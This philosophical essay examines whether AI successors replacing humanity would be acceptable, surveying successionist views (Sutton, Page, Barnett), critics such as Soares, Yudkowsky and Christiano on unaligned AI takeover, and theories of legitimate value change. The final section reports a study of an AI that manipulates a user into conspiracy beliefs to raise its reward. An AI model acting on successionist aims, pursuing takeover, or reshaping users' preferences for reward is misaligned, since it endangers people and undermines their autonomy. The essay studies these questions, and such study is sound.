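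Sutton is right that an off button for a person would be monstrous. But a child starts out weak and grows up among many adults who can restrain her, so her parents don't need one. There might be no one able to restrain a powerful AI. Saad (2025) and a co-author argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. Sutton's comparison draws attention to the first danger but does not reduce the second.

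His remark about extinction is conditional. Someone could agree that humans should not stand in the way of the best possible universe and still deny that the best universe would be one without humans. Daniel Faggella, the host of The Trajectory, sets a similar condition for what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future.

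Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks people underestimate the odds of a valuable successor. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that many of them picture the stereotypical paperclip maximizer and assume AIs will have alien or "random" preferences unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. Part of his evidence is a Twitter poll he ran himself, which is weak support. In his view, if our aim is the greatest total wellbeing, whoever has it, it is quite unclear whether aligning AIs with human preferences makes the future better or worse, though alignment clearly helps the people now alive. He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, with eight billion deaths, but wouldn't destroy all future value, because a civilization of AIs would continue.

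### The quarrel over successionism

Price's 2025 essay gave the view a wide audience. He called its adherents "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and said their doctrines contained a distaste for the human body and a version of "might makes right". The second accusation fits Page's reported wish to "let the best minds win" better than it fits Sutton's talk of the best universe, unless Sutton thinks that whoever wins is the best. The headline of Landymore's report on the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes well beyond what Sutton said. Being willing to accept an outcome under some condition isn't the same as hoping for it, and Sutton stated his view openly.

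It is hard to tell how common successionism is. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold it but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". His impression comes from conferences and dinners. By May 2026, Vox had covered the subject in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which called for a new humanism before the "successionists" win.

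Each side has explained the other's beliefs as a kind of infection. Lanier says he has heard researchers suggest that having children makes people too committed to the human species, as if a "mind virus" caused them to favour people over AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that because AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, we should expect the spread of ideologies that present our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be how some people become successionists, but a comforting belief can still be true, just as a mother can be right about the value of human life although she started thinking about it when her daughter was born.

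The critics of successionism also disagree about how much of it to reject. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* agrees that many versions are obviously bad and that we should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. But they think it is illegitimate to rule out every version now, because any answer to what makes a life valuable might turn out to favour something other than humans.

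### Caring about a mind and approving of its values

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says he could side with either Page or Musk in their quarrel, depending on the story he imagines. In the optimistic story, AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams and live peacefully with humans for a while. They then colonize the galaxy, where they form squabbling factions, build monuments to great robots, and make art that we could follow no better than a caveman could follow *Ulysses*. Humans stay on Earth or die out. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander would be content with the first future but not the second, though neither is human.

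He then lists what would make the difference. He would feel a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe, and we don't know whether every sufficiently clever system is conscious. He would be happier with a society of distinct individuals than with a hive mind. Physics would survive under almost any goal, since even a paperclip maximizer needs it, but music might not, because it may be an accident of how the human brain developed. He also doesn't expect humans to merge with AIs, which would have made our successors partly human, since people have never merged with tools like swords or cars. In chess, teams of a grandmaster and a computer could beat computers for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing.

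Even if everything on this list went well, Alexander would have a reservation. Suppose an alien fleet, more advanced than us and just as conscious, is coming to kill us and take our resources, and we find a trick that would defeat it. He bets that even Page would use the trick. Alexander doesn't think this would be specieism, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property. This explains why we may resist a violent replacement, but if we die out quietly before the Descendants, we have to judge them by the list.

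Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Hanson reviewed, also accepts most of the cosmopolitan view. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he writes that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could hardly understand. But he expects a future with no fun in it. He tells a parable in which humans meet the drones of an Ant Queen, who would like to murder us and lay eggs in our corpses. The humans ask whether it is in the nature of sentient life to respect other sentient life, and the drones reply that this is just a human trait.

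Soares doesn't mind whether an AI shares his liking for vanilla ice cream, but he wants it to care that everyone gets ice cream they enjoy. He thinks this broader wish is just as much a human value, that minds in general don't come to share it, and that AIs will have it only if somebody works out how to give it to them. On this view, Page would be mistaken if he expected AIs to be as cosmopolitan as he is, because valuing an ant queen's happiness doesn't make her value ours.

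In another parable, an AI that began by predicting text destroys all life within reach. It then fills galaxies with puppet-shows in which vaguely human figures act out drives the AI acquired in training. The shows are complex, since the puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody is watching and nothing in them has feelings. This case is difficult for Hanson's essay because the AI learned from us and its shows carry traces of our culture, so it seems to count as a descendant on his definition. Hanson would reply that such an outcome is very unlikely, and Soares says he is stating his position here more than arguing for it. But if the puppet-shows would be a bad future, then descent from us isn't enough to make a future good. The Descendants in our running example might pass Soares's test, provided they enjoy their work and their copies.

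Some writers want our descendants to stay closer to human. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* treats humanness as morally valuable in itself and proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which asks whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare and whether anything in his work would still be reflected in it. We can imagine the Ancestors applying a similar test to us, with their hymns in place of his plays. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* gives a better argument for staying close to human. If satisfying a mind's goals were enough to create value, a universe of paperclips would be wonderful, and so perhaps would an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure". The author concludes that other minds' experiences matter only so far as they resemble ours. A commenter replies that a species without humour would judge humour worthless by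 the same reasoning, and would be wrong. The author denies that anyone could show it was wrong.

### When an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In a 2018 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* is a later attempt to analyse his answer. Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's interests count, so that we could wrong it, from whether it would be good for that AI to take over the future. People tend to merge these questions when they call AIs our descendants. An AI might have interests that count and still be a terrible successor, just as some people are terrible rulers. Christiano thought the question of which AIs would be good successors was perhaps the most important in moral philosophy at the time.

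Christiano also questions the comparison with children. Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and he thinks this is because they picture the children we raise. The corporations we create would be an equally accurate comparison. An automated soft-drinks company that spread through the universe, pursuing some goal descended from profit, would be our offspring too, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He also worries that we may sympathize with AIs for bad reasons.

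Christiano's main example of an unaligned AI that might be a good successor is a simulated civilization. We would run a simulation of Earth until evolution produced intelligent beings, wait until they were nearly as advanced as we are, then show them the real world and hand over control of it. Nobody would have designed them to share our values. Christiano considers this because of a version of the golden rule. If we would want other civilizations to do this for beings like us, perhaps we should do it for the simulated beings. He suggests handing over control only to the extent that we think they would have done the same in our place. Critics pointed out that we would have to predict the behaviour of aliens whose societies we barely understand, which could be as hard as alignment.

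Even if we knew how to build a successor that was probably good, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because we could still hand over the future later, after more thought, whereas we probably couldn't take it back. A successionist can accept this reason to wait, provided that waiting doesn't do too much harm. A cosmopolitan like Barnett would say that it does, because it would delay AI-driven medicine that might save lives.

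In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano told Soares that Soares was not engaging with what Hanson and Sutton actually think. In Christiano's summary, they grant that humans would prefer a universe shaped by humans, but think we shouldn't make huge sacrifices for it or keep AIs as slaves forever, for reasons that amount to the ancestor argument. The summary also adds that the AIs' world would be neither sterile nor boring, a premise the argument about descent left out. Christiano says the paperclip example undermines cosmopolitan intuitions only because it is so unrealistic.

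Christiano's own disagreement with Soares is narrower. Soares and Yudkowsky expect AIs to care so little about us that they will kill us for our atoms. Christiano answers that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that he has seen no good argument that AIs will almost certainly lack even this. Letting us live would take only a tiny share of the universe's resources. Soares doubts that slight kindness would help, because a powerful mind might "help" us in ways we would hate. He says he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same money could turn them into creatures who understand friendship. Christiano thinks most people would ask the fish, or leave them alone. Another commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, yet wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

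Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and that allowing one would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

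## The case for judging the future by our own values

A bias is a systematic departure from some standard. A kitchen scale that adds fifty grams to everything is biased because its readings depart from the true weight. So a critic who calls it a bias to want friendship to survive into the future has to name the standard that this preference departs from.

A critic can often show someone that she is mistaken by her own standards. If she wants money only for security, and chasing it makes her less secure, then chasing it is a mistake. If she thinks suffering matters no matter who feels it, but ignores the suffering of minds that run on computers, he can point to the value she has neglected. She makes these corrections using her final values, the things she cares about for their own sake. If she still values friendship this way after he has checked her facts, her means and her consistency, she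 has no further standard to judge it by. He can judge it by his own values, but that shows only that their values differ, not that hers are mistaken.

There may also be a standard that isn't based on anyone's values, depending on what "better" refers to. Even then, the critic would have to show that friendship fails by that standard. Pointing out that she judges by her own values isn't enough, because the critic does the same.

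### Gandhi and the murder pill

A thought experiment that writers on LessWrong have discussed since at least 2010 illustrates this. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, enjoy doing it, and be glad he took the pill. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that if he wanted to kill, he probably would. The prospect of being glad later doesn't tempt him, because he has to decide while he still abhors killing.

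His reasoning has three steps:

1. He judges an option by what it would lead to.
2. He judges those results by the values he has when he chooses.
3. A change in his own values is an option like any other, so he judges it in the same way.

Gandhi can judge the murder pill by his current values, rather than by values he doesn't yet have, without thinking that his values are special or should never change. He might gladly take a pill that made him more patient. He might even take the murder pill if someone would otherwise kill a thousand people.

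The pill would change Gandhi's own mind, whereas our descendants are other people. But Gandhi refused it for the sake of the victims, so he would have the same reason to object if it were meant for his grandson. That reason doesn't settle what he may do to stop his grandson from taking it.

Real value change also tends to be gradual. In 2012 Scott Alexander published a version in which each pill makes Gandhi only slightly more willing to murder and comes with a large payment. Gandhi might accept one pill, since he could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill leaves him less opposed to murder when he considers the next, so he may choose sensibly by his current values every time and still reach a result that would have appalled him at the start. Alexander advises picking a stopping point in advance and binding yourself to it. Perhaps the Ancestors turned into us in this way, with each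 generation giving up a little piety that it no longer much missed. That wouldn't make the result bad, but even if every generation was content with its own change, we couldn't infer that the first would have approved of the result.

### Wanting what we value to last

While Gandhi wants to prevent a harm, someone who loves music or friendship wants something to continue. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that wanting this is close to being part of loving such things, and he argued for this view in the Tanner lectures that became *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks how you would react if you learned that you would live to a normal old age, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects most people would be profoundly dismayed, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten their own lives.

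According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Scheffler thinks the news would also affect what we do in the meantime. We might see weaker reasons to pursue some projects, care less about them, or stop believing they were worthwhile. The most vulnerable projects are those that could succeed only in the distant future, such as the search for a cure that is generations away. Scheffler takes the dismay as evidence that valuing is conservative. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to be preserved."

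We would doubt that a man treasured the poetry of a dying language if he had no objection to everyone forgetting it. If Scheffler is right that valuing something involves wanting it to last, then criticizing a woman for wanting friendship to last amounts to criticizing her for valuing friendship. G. A. Cohen defended a related conservatism about valuable things that already exist.

Scheffler's example is about the end of everything, though, whereas the Descendants would carry on. In her comments on the lectures, summarized in *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggests that losing the human practice of valuing things dismays us more than losing our particular projects. If so, the Descendants might be some comfort, since they value output passionately.

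We can separate these explanations by imagining different news. Suppose you learn that people will flourish for another million years but nobody born after the next century will ever have a friend. Most of us would probably find this sad, though less terrible than the end of the world. Scheffler's explanation accounts for the sadness, and Shiffrin's suggestion explains why we would find the news less terrible.

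*Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, another reply in *The Journal of Ethics*, argues that the dismay is less closely tied to conservatism than Scheffler supposes. That weakens his evidence, but the man who treasures the poetry would be puzzling even without the doomsday scenario. A more serious limit is that other reasons may outweigh the one Scheffler gives us for wanting something sustained. The Ancestors had the same kind of reason to want us to keep their rites.

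### Williams on loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams defended a different attachment, to human beings as such, in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". In his own summary, on the University of Oregon's page *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who compare this attachment to racism are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe". Grau (2016) explains the argument in detail and defends it in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

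Williams starts by claiming that our ethics comes from us. The universe has no point of view from which humans either do or don't matter more than other creatures. They matter more *to us*. When critics ask for a justification, people usually list human abilities such as language and culture, but it's hard to say what makes these better than the amazing abilities of insects, except that we value them.

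Critics who give up the preference for humans usually replace it with a preference for something else, such as sentience, rationality or the capacity for moral choice. Williams asks why they chose those properties. If the reason is that we care about those properties, we care about being human too. If the critics think the properties are "simply better", they seem to assume that the universe itself favors those properties.

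He then imagines wiser and better aliens who decide that the world would improve if they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. This case is unusually close to the question about descendants, because nobody has to die and only values change. Williams suspects that people who care only about properties like rationality would have to collaborate with the aliens, since by their own standards their wish to resist might be another self-serving prejudice. Someone who resists can appeal to loyalty to her species. Williams thinks we already have this idea, and compares it to the loyalty of an ethnic or cultural group that another group wants to absorb. He recognizes how much lying and violence such loyalty has involved.

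The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species can't be what matters. Grau replies that Williams has in mind the ordinary idea of a human being, which is much older than biology and would include our silicon neighbours. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes loyalty to human beings harder to use against artificial descendants. If the silicon neighbours count because they share our way of life, then a mind that shared our jokes and our grief might count too. The Descendants in the running example would still have a weak claim, but because of what they care about rather than what they are made of.

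The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics also don't need a cosmic viewpoint to disagree with Williams. A person can judge from a thoroughly human point of view that humans aren't more important. Grau more or less accepts this. On his reading, Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and is indifferent to humanity, except that her values have no firmer foundation than Williams's. Williams therefore shows that we may favour humanity, but not that everyone has to.

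In *Bernard Williams*, Jeff McMahan makes a more damaging criticism. He agrees that a special relationship can strengthen our reasons to help someone, but thinks it hardly affects our reasons not to harm people. If the boy in front of me turns out not to be my son, my reason not to kill him is just as strong. McMahan also thinks that belonging to the same species is a very weak tie, comparable to belonging to the same race. Under the first point, loyalty might still justify spending money to keep friendship alive, but not mistreating Descendants who already exist. The second point is a weaker objection to someone who would miss friendship, because her complaint doesn't depend on sharing a species.

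### What a partial inheritance could lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think we can simply expect the future to do well by our values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that it will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped in detail by "human morals and metamorals", meaning our values together with the values we use to revise them. He imagines a critic who would be happy with a galaxy full of agents nothing like us, so long as they found value in their own goals. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with that too, and he expects strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures if things go right. But he thinks even that future has to be shaped by our values.

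Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. Suppose a mind has all our values except our dislike of repetition. It works out which experience is best and then replays it until the end of time. Every moment may be joyful, but he thinks nearly everything worthwhile has been lost. In a similar case, a mind cares about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it constantly feels that it has helped a friend without ever helping one. In another, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious and so can't enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

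Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent mind need not get bored, even though trying new things is useful. A mind that wants only paperclips will look for better ways of making them until further searching would lose it more paperclips than it gained, and will then use its best method again and again. Evolution presumably made our ancestors dislike repetition because exploring helped them, but we now want novelty for its own sake, and a mind with a different history needn't share that desire. He imagines aliens whose whole civilization plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over.

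He allows for some repetition, since we don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking. We want novelty at a level between such general activities and small details like the colour of a few pixels, where there is still something to learn.

A commenter, apparently Hanson since other readers reply to "Robin", asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and may want a new car mainly for status. Another reader replied that such people's lives vary more than they seem to, and that they would find true repetition unbearable. The second reader seems right about the extreme case, since even a man who has gone bowling every Friday for forty years has not had the same evening each time. But Hanson's observation suggests that people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does.

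Hanson also wrote in a comment on *Value is Fragile* that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we call evolution's path to our values fortunate because we judge it by those same values. This accounts for the apparent coincidence, but it doesn't show how often other evolved minds would have values we could appreciate, and we have only ourselves as a sample.

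How much a future loses by lacking one value depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1. If we add the scores, a future that scores 0 on one feature and 1 on the rest gets nine tenths of the maximum. If we multiply them, it gets zero, and a future that scores 0.9 on every feature gets only about 0.35. Yudkowsky's examples suggest multiplication, at least for consciousness and novelty. The philosopher William MacAskill also discusses value as a product of factors in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), which uses "eutopia" for a future that comes close to the best we could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, concludes that the future could fall far short of eutopia even with abundance, no obvious catastrophe, and most people getting what they want for themselves.

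That is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. The essay acknowledges that a future can fall far short of the best and still be wonderful. The weaker claim is enough for someone who wants to protect friendship. She can think losing it would be very bad without thinking that everything else would become worthless.

The stronger claim may also rule out too much. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would welcome a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, they would destroy nearly all value. If small differences in values are ruinous once someone very powerful acts on them, we can't trust most other people with the future, or even ourselves after a book or a love affair has changed us slightly. Carlsmith imagines someone concluding that his present self must become dictator at once, before he changes. This isn't Yudkowsky's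 view, and Carlsmith thinks many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different". Removing consciousness from a future isn't like changing the music people enjoy in it. So anyone who defends present values has to say which differences matter.

### Which rung of the ladder

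Hanson pressed Grace on this by asking her about music. His example moves from a song to its genre to music and then to more abstract categories, and it bothers him that no principle determines where to stop. The wording here comes from Lantz, who warns that he edited and compressed their recorded conversation, which Grace announced in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*.

Hanson's reason for doubt applies to more than music. Economists infer what people value from what they choose. Their estimates are fairly precise for options close to those people have faced, but very vague for distant ones. Nobody has chosen between a galaxy with music and a galaxy with some unknown successor to music. When Hanson considers such choices, he finds that he has no strong feelings. If our values really don't apply to the far future, we can't complain that it violates them.

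Grace replies, in Lantz's paraphrase, that valuing a thing is reason enough to want it kept. This is close to Scheffler's claim, and it leaves open which rung to choose. But another of Grace's examples shows how a person might find out. She enjoys broccoli, but she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy a different food, as long as she still had food she liked. Her attachment to broccoli depends on her enjoying it, so she loses nothing if her tastes change. A person can test her attachment to friendship the same way, by asking whether she would mind its disappearance if nobody wanted it any more. Many people would, and those people value friendship itself, not just the satisfaction of whoever wants it.

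She may also care about several rungs at once. Losing a favourite song would matter a little to her, losing the genre would matter more, and losing all music would matter more still. She needs a principle for stopping at a particular rung only if one rung has to contain everything she cares about.

Defining our values too abstractly is also a problem, because a very abstract value is easy to satisfy in a way that misses the point. When Grace tells Hanson that she wants future minds to have experiences, he suggests adding an "experience" module to every AI, which he thinks would be cheap. Grace isn't sure that conscious joy can be added like that. She also describes a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is fairly sure that this world lacks whatever she cares about, even though she can't say exactly what that is. This seems right, and it answers part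 of Hanson's doubt, because people with vague values can still clearly reject some futures, even if they can't judge many others.

A commenter on Grace's announcement accepts Hanson's point that people don't know their values well enough to judge very unfamiliar situations, but sees it as a reason to wait. The commenter argues that we might learn to judge particular directions of change, and that trying would be worth more than ten years out of a billion. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggests something similar, and Hanson replies that delay probably wouldn't make a difference in the long run.

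### The slaveholder's version

A slaveholder in Virginia in 1830 could have used every argument in this section. He judged by his own final values, would have refused a pill that made him an abolitionist, wanted his way of life to last, and was loyal to people he regarded as his own kind. He might have said that a future without masters and servants would have lost something valuable. If the arguments work for him, perhaps they prove too much.

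The usual reply is that the slaveholder is wrong in what he values, and that his loyalty to those values is not a separate mistake. We condemn him because slavery torments people, and we would condemn his views just as much if he held them lightly and expected to drop them next year. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, would surely have refused a pill that made him content with it, and nobody thinks he was biased. Both men are equally firm in their values, so firmness can't be the fault.

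This is a good reply to a critic who says that loyalty to one's own values is always a bias, but it is little use to someone who wonders whether his own values are like the slaveholder's. The slaveholder also thinks his values are good, and he may feel as confident as Douglass did. Telling him to be loyal only to good values doesn't help him find out whether his are good.

He can do better if he separates his present verdicts from the dispositions by which he corrects them, such as curiosity, sympathy and openness to argument. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill whether he was loyal to his verdicts or to these dispositions. But if he were loyal only to his verdict against killing, he would have the same reason to avoid an argument that a particular war is just, since it too might lead him to approve of killing. Loyalty to the dispositions would let him refuse the pill and still listen to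 the argument. Yudkowsky allows for this by including "metamorals" in what the future should inherit. He says that people always give up an old rule because of some higher criterion. Williams likewise thought that listening to our sympathies and extending them to other animals is already a human disposition.

A doubter can use this distinction to check his own values. Defenders of slavery worked hard to suppress certain ideas. Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. If someone can keep his values only by avoiding certain books, or certain people's accounts of their own lives, he has reason to suspect those values, even if he doesn't already know which values are good.

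Passing this check proves much less than failing it. Many slaveholders heard the arguments and wrote long replies, but their sympathy did not extend to the people they owned. The choice of dispositions is also open to dispute. An Ancestor might say that people should correct moral errors by consulting their elders, and that curiosity leads the young astray. We prefer curiosity partly because of values we already have. Still, a slaveholder who keeps listening to objections has a chance of recognizing his wrongdoing, which he would lose by shutting out every challenge.

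Suppose the Descendants inherited our curiosity and sympathy, listened carefully to the case for friendship, and gave it up anyway. Someone loyal only to those dispositions would have to accept their decision, whereas Grace could grant that they had listened and still think that something she valued was lost.

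## The case that the way values change is what counts

If the Descendants give up friendship only after considering it fairly, Grace has little reason to complain about how they decided. But if a company instead trained the taste for friendship out of them because it thought friends wasted working hours, many people would object, including some who don't care much about friendship.

People who judge changes in values by how they come about take a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. They welcome some changes and call others corruption, so they don't think we should accept whatever values come next or that the future must keep ours.

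Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, has developed a version of this position. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are unproblematic while others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect which changes happen. She concludes that AI could do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies both concerns to whole societies. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government came to power rather than how well it governs. A fairly elected government can therefore be legitimate even if it governs badly.

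### Five cases and five tests

- *Addiction.* A man takes painkillers after an operation and ends up caring more about the pills than about his children.
- *Indoctrination.* A youth organisation keeps a boy away from other opinions and rewards him for reporting his parents, until he loves the regime.
- *Conversion.* A woman with no religion goes to church with a friend, and a year later she loves God above everything else.
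- *Music.* A student who finds symphonies dull takes a class and comes to love them.
- *Replacement.* The old are pious and the young never were. The old die without changing their minds, and piety disappears.

Nearly everyone would accept the student's change and object to the man's and the boy's. People disagree about the convert, and it isn't obvious what to say about the replacement. We might ask whether the change came from better information, whether it was a response to reasons, whether the person consented to it, whether the person approves of it afterwards, and whether it happened without a manipulator. The results look roughly like this:

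| | Better information | Response to reasons | Consent | Later approval | No manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Fails | Fails | He chose the pills, not the craving | Usually fails | Often passes |
| Indoctrination | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Conversion | Disputed | Varies | Usually passes | Passes | Varies |
| Music | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
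| Replacement | Nobody learned anything | Nobody changed his mind | Nobody asked | The young approve | Varies |

An instructor can make children hate a neighbouring people without saying anything false, by teaching them only about real crimes that its members committed. This is indoctrination, so a test that approves of changes caused by better information has to cover the facts that someone never hears. It also has to settle whether experience counts as information. The music student learns a few facts about sonatas, but more importantly, she learns what it is like to follow a symphony. If that counts, so does the man's knowledge of how the pills feel. The convert thinks she has learned the most important fact there is, and her atheist brother thinks she has learned nothing. They can't apply the test until they agree on whether God exists.

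### Learning to care about something new

The music student is the favourite example of Agnes Callard, a philosopher who co-hosts a podcast with Hanson. *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (Leiter Reports, 2018) excerpts a conversation in which she asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about. This is puzzling because the best reason to listen to symphonies is how good they are, which the student can't yet appreciate.

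Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains Callard's answer with two students. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without understanding music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would reject any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. Callard says that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, one side of which appeals to the person she is now, while the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) argues that more familiar kinds of reason can't fill this role.

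Katsafanas thinks they can. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. As he ran more, it hurt less, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his own fatigue. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons as he went on. The student's change is rational on both accounts, so it doesn't matter much here who is right.

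The example also helps to distinguish Jane from the boy. Both respond to rewards, but Jane uses the chocolate to reach a goal she already has, and would give it up if it didn't help, whereas the organisation praises the boy to steer him toward the goal it has chosen for him.

Two of Katsafanas's remarks limit how far we can extend this account. He notes first that Callard's aspirants all have models, people who already value the thing and can show them how to value it. We have no such teachers for most of the Descendants' way of life, so nobody today could aspire to it as Jane aspires to love music. He also says that he once longed to play in sandboxes and later to drive fast cars, and that both desires went away without his doing anything, which nobody would call corruption. A change can be harmless without being a response to reasons, so we can't decide which changes to resist only by asking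 whether they respond to reasons.

### Agreeing to a change

A person may consent to a change without being able to understand it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but you can't know what it is like until you try, and by then you will judge it with a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. You can't use your present values to work out how good the new life would be, but you can decide whether you want to discover who you would become.

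Callard's answer, as Thomason's review *Aspiration* describes it, is that people become parents gradually. They spend time with children and imagine having their own, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is one step in a long process. According to another review, The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that deliberation ends in a single decision and that the change then happens by itself. If she is right, would-be parents can consent in stages and know more each time. But gradual consent isn't enough to make a change acceptable, since the man with the painkillers also took them one at a time, and each pill left him less able to refuse the next.

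People can also knowingly consent to a change in their values and still lose something. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on holiday in Europe and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily Fitbit goals. Nguyen calls this value capture. An institution or device offers someone with rich or half-formed values a simplified version of them, often a number, which comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their circumstances.

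Many people buy a Fitbit because they expect it to motivate them, so lack of consent can't be the problem. Nguyen says in a note that he once tried to explain the harm as a loss of autonomy, but gave that up because even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others. He is undecided about whether a better version could work. He now mainly argues that captured values fit people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and came home restored. A friend had taught him to hear what was thrilling in jazz, but she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved it in exactly her way.

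Nguyen therefore thinks we should take part in shaping our values mainly because we then tend to get ones that suit us. Someone else might hold that a person has a claim to shape her own values even if a committee would do it better. The two views have different implications for the Descendants. If a company designed minds that flourished on nothing but output, Nguyen's argument about fit would give us little reason to object, but the claim to shape one's own values would still give us some.

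### An AI that can change what its user wants

Later approval is the easiest test to apply, because we can ask the person. But successful indoctrination produces approval too, just as it makes people glad of the past that formed them, so the boy will be grateful to the organisation. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a willing addict, who would try to get his craving back if it faded. So approval counts for something only if the change itself didn't produce it, and we need another test to find out whether it did.

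Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually describe an AI's task with a fixed reward function, which represents what a person wants and scores the results of the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues instead assign a separate reward function to each cognitive state the person might be in, including his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state as well as the world, and the same event can score differently depending on the person's state. If no way of acting is best according to every reward function he could come to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

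In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but the first exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, exposing him at every one of *H* steps totals −100 + 100 × (*H* − 1), or 100 × (*H* − 2). With three or more steps, this is better than doing nothing, so the AI converts him. If only Bob's final judgment counts, converting him is best even with one step.

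Going by what Bob wanted at the start works as a remedy if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a believer, though, the AI keeps him one, and pulls him back if he comes to his senses. Going by someone's initial wishes can also make them miserable. In a case that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that followed Derek's early wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

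The paper compares eight rules in all. The AI could follow the preferences Bob would have had without it, but then it could not help him improve on them. A rule that forbids any influence on his preferences often leaves the AI nothing to do. An AI that looks only one step ahead may still serve clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them distrust it later. Someone could choose one set of preferences as correct, but would have to justify the choice. The AI could also act only in ways that every possible version of Bob would find at least as good as having no AI. That protects all of them, but in Bob's case it means doing nothing.

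Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to whose preferences should count. In their model, everyone's preferences are known perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of them. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

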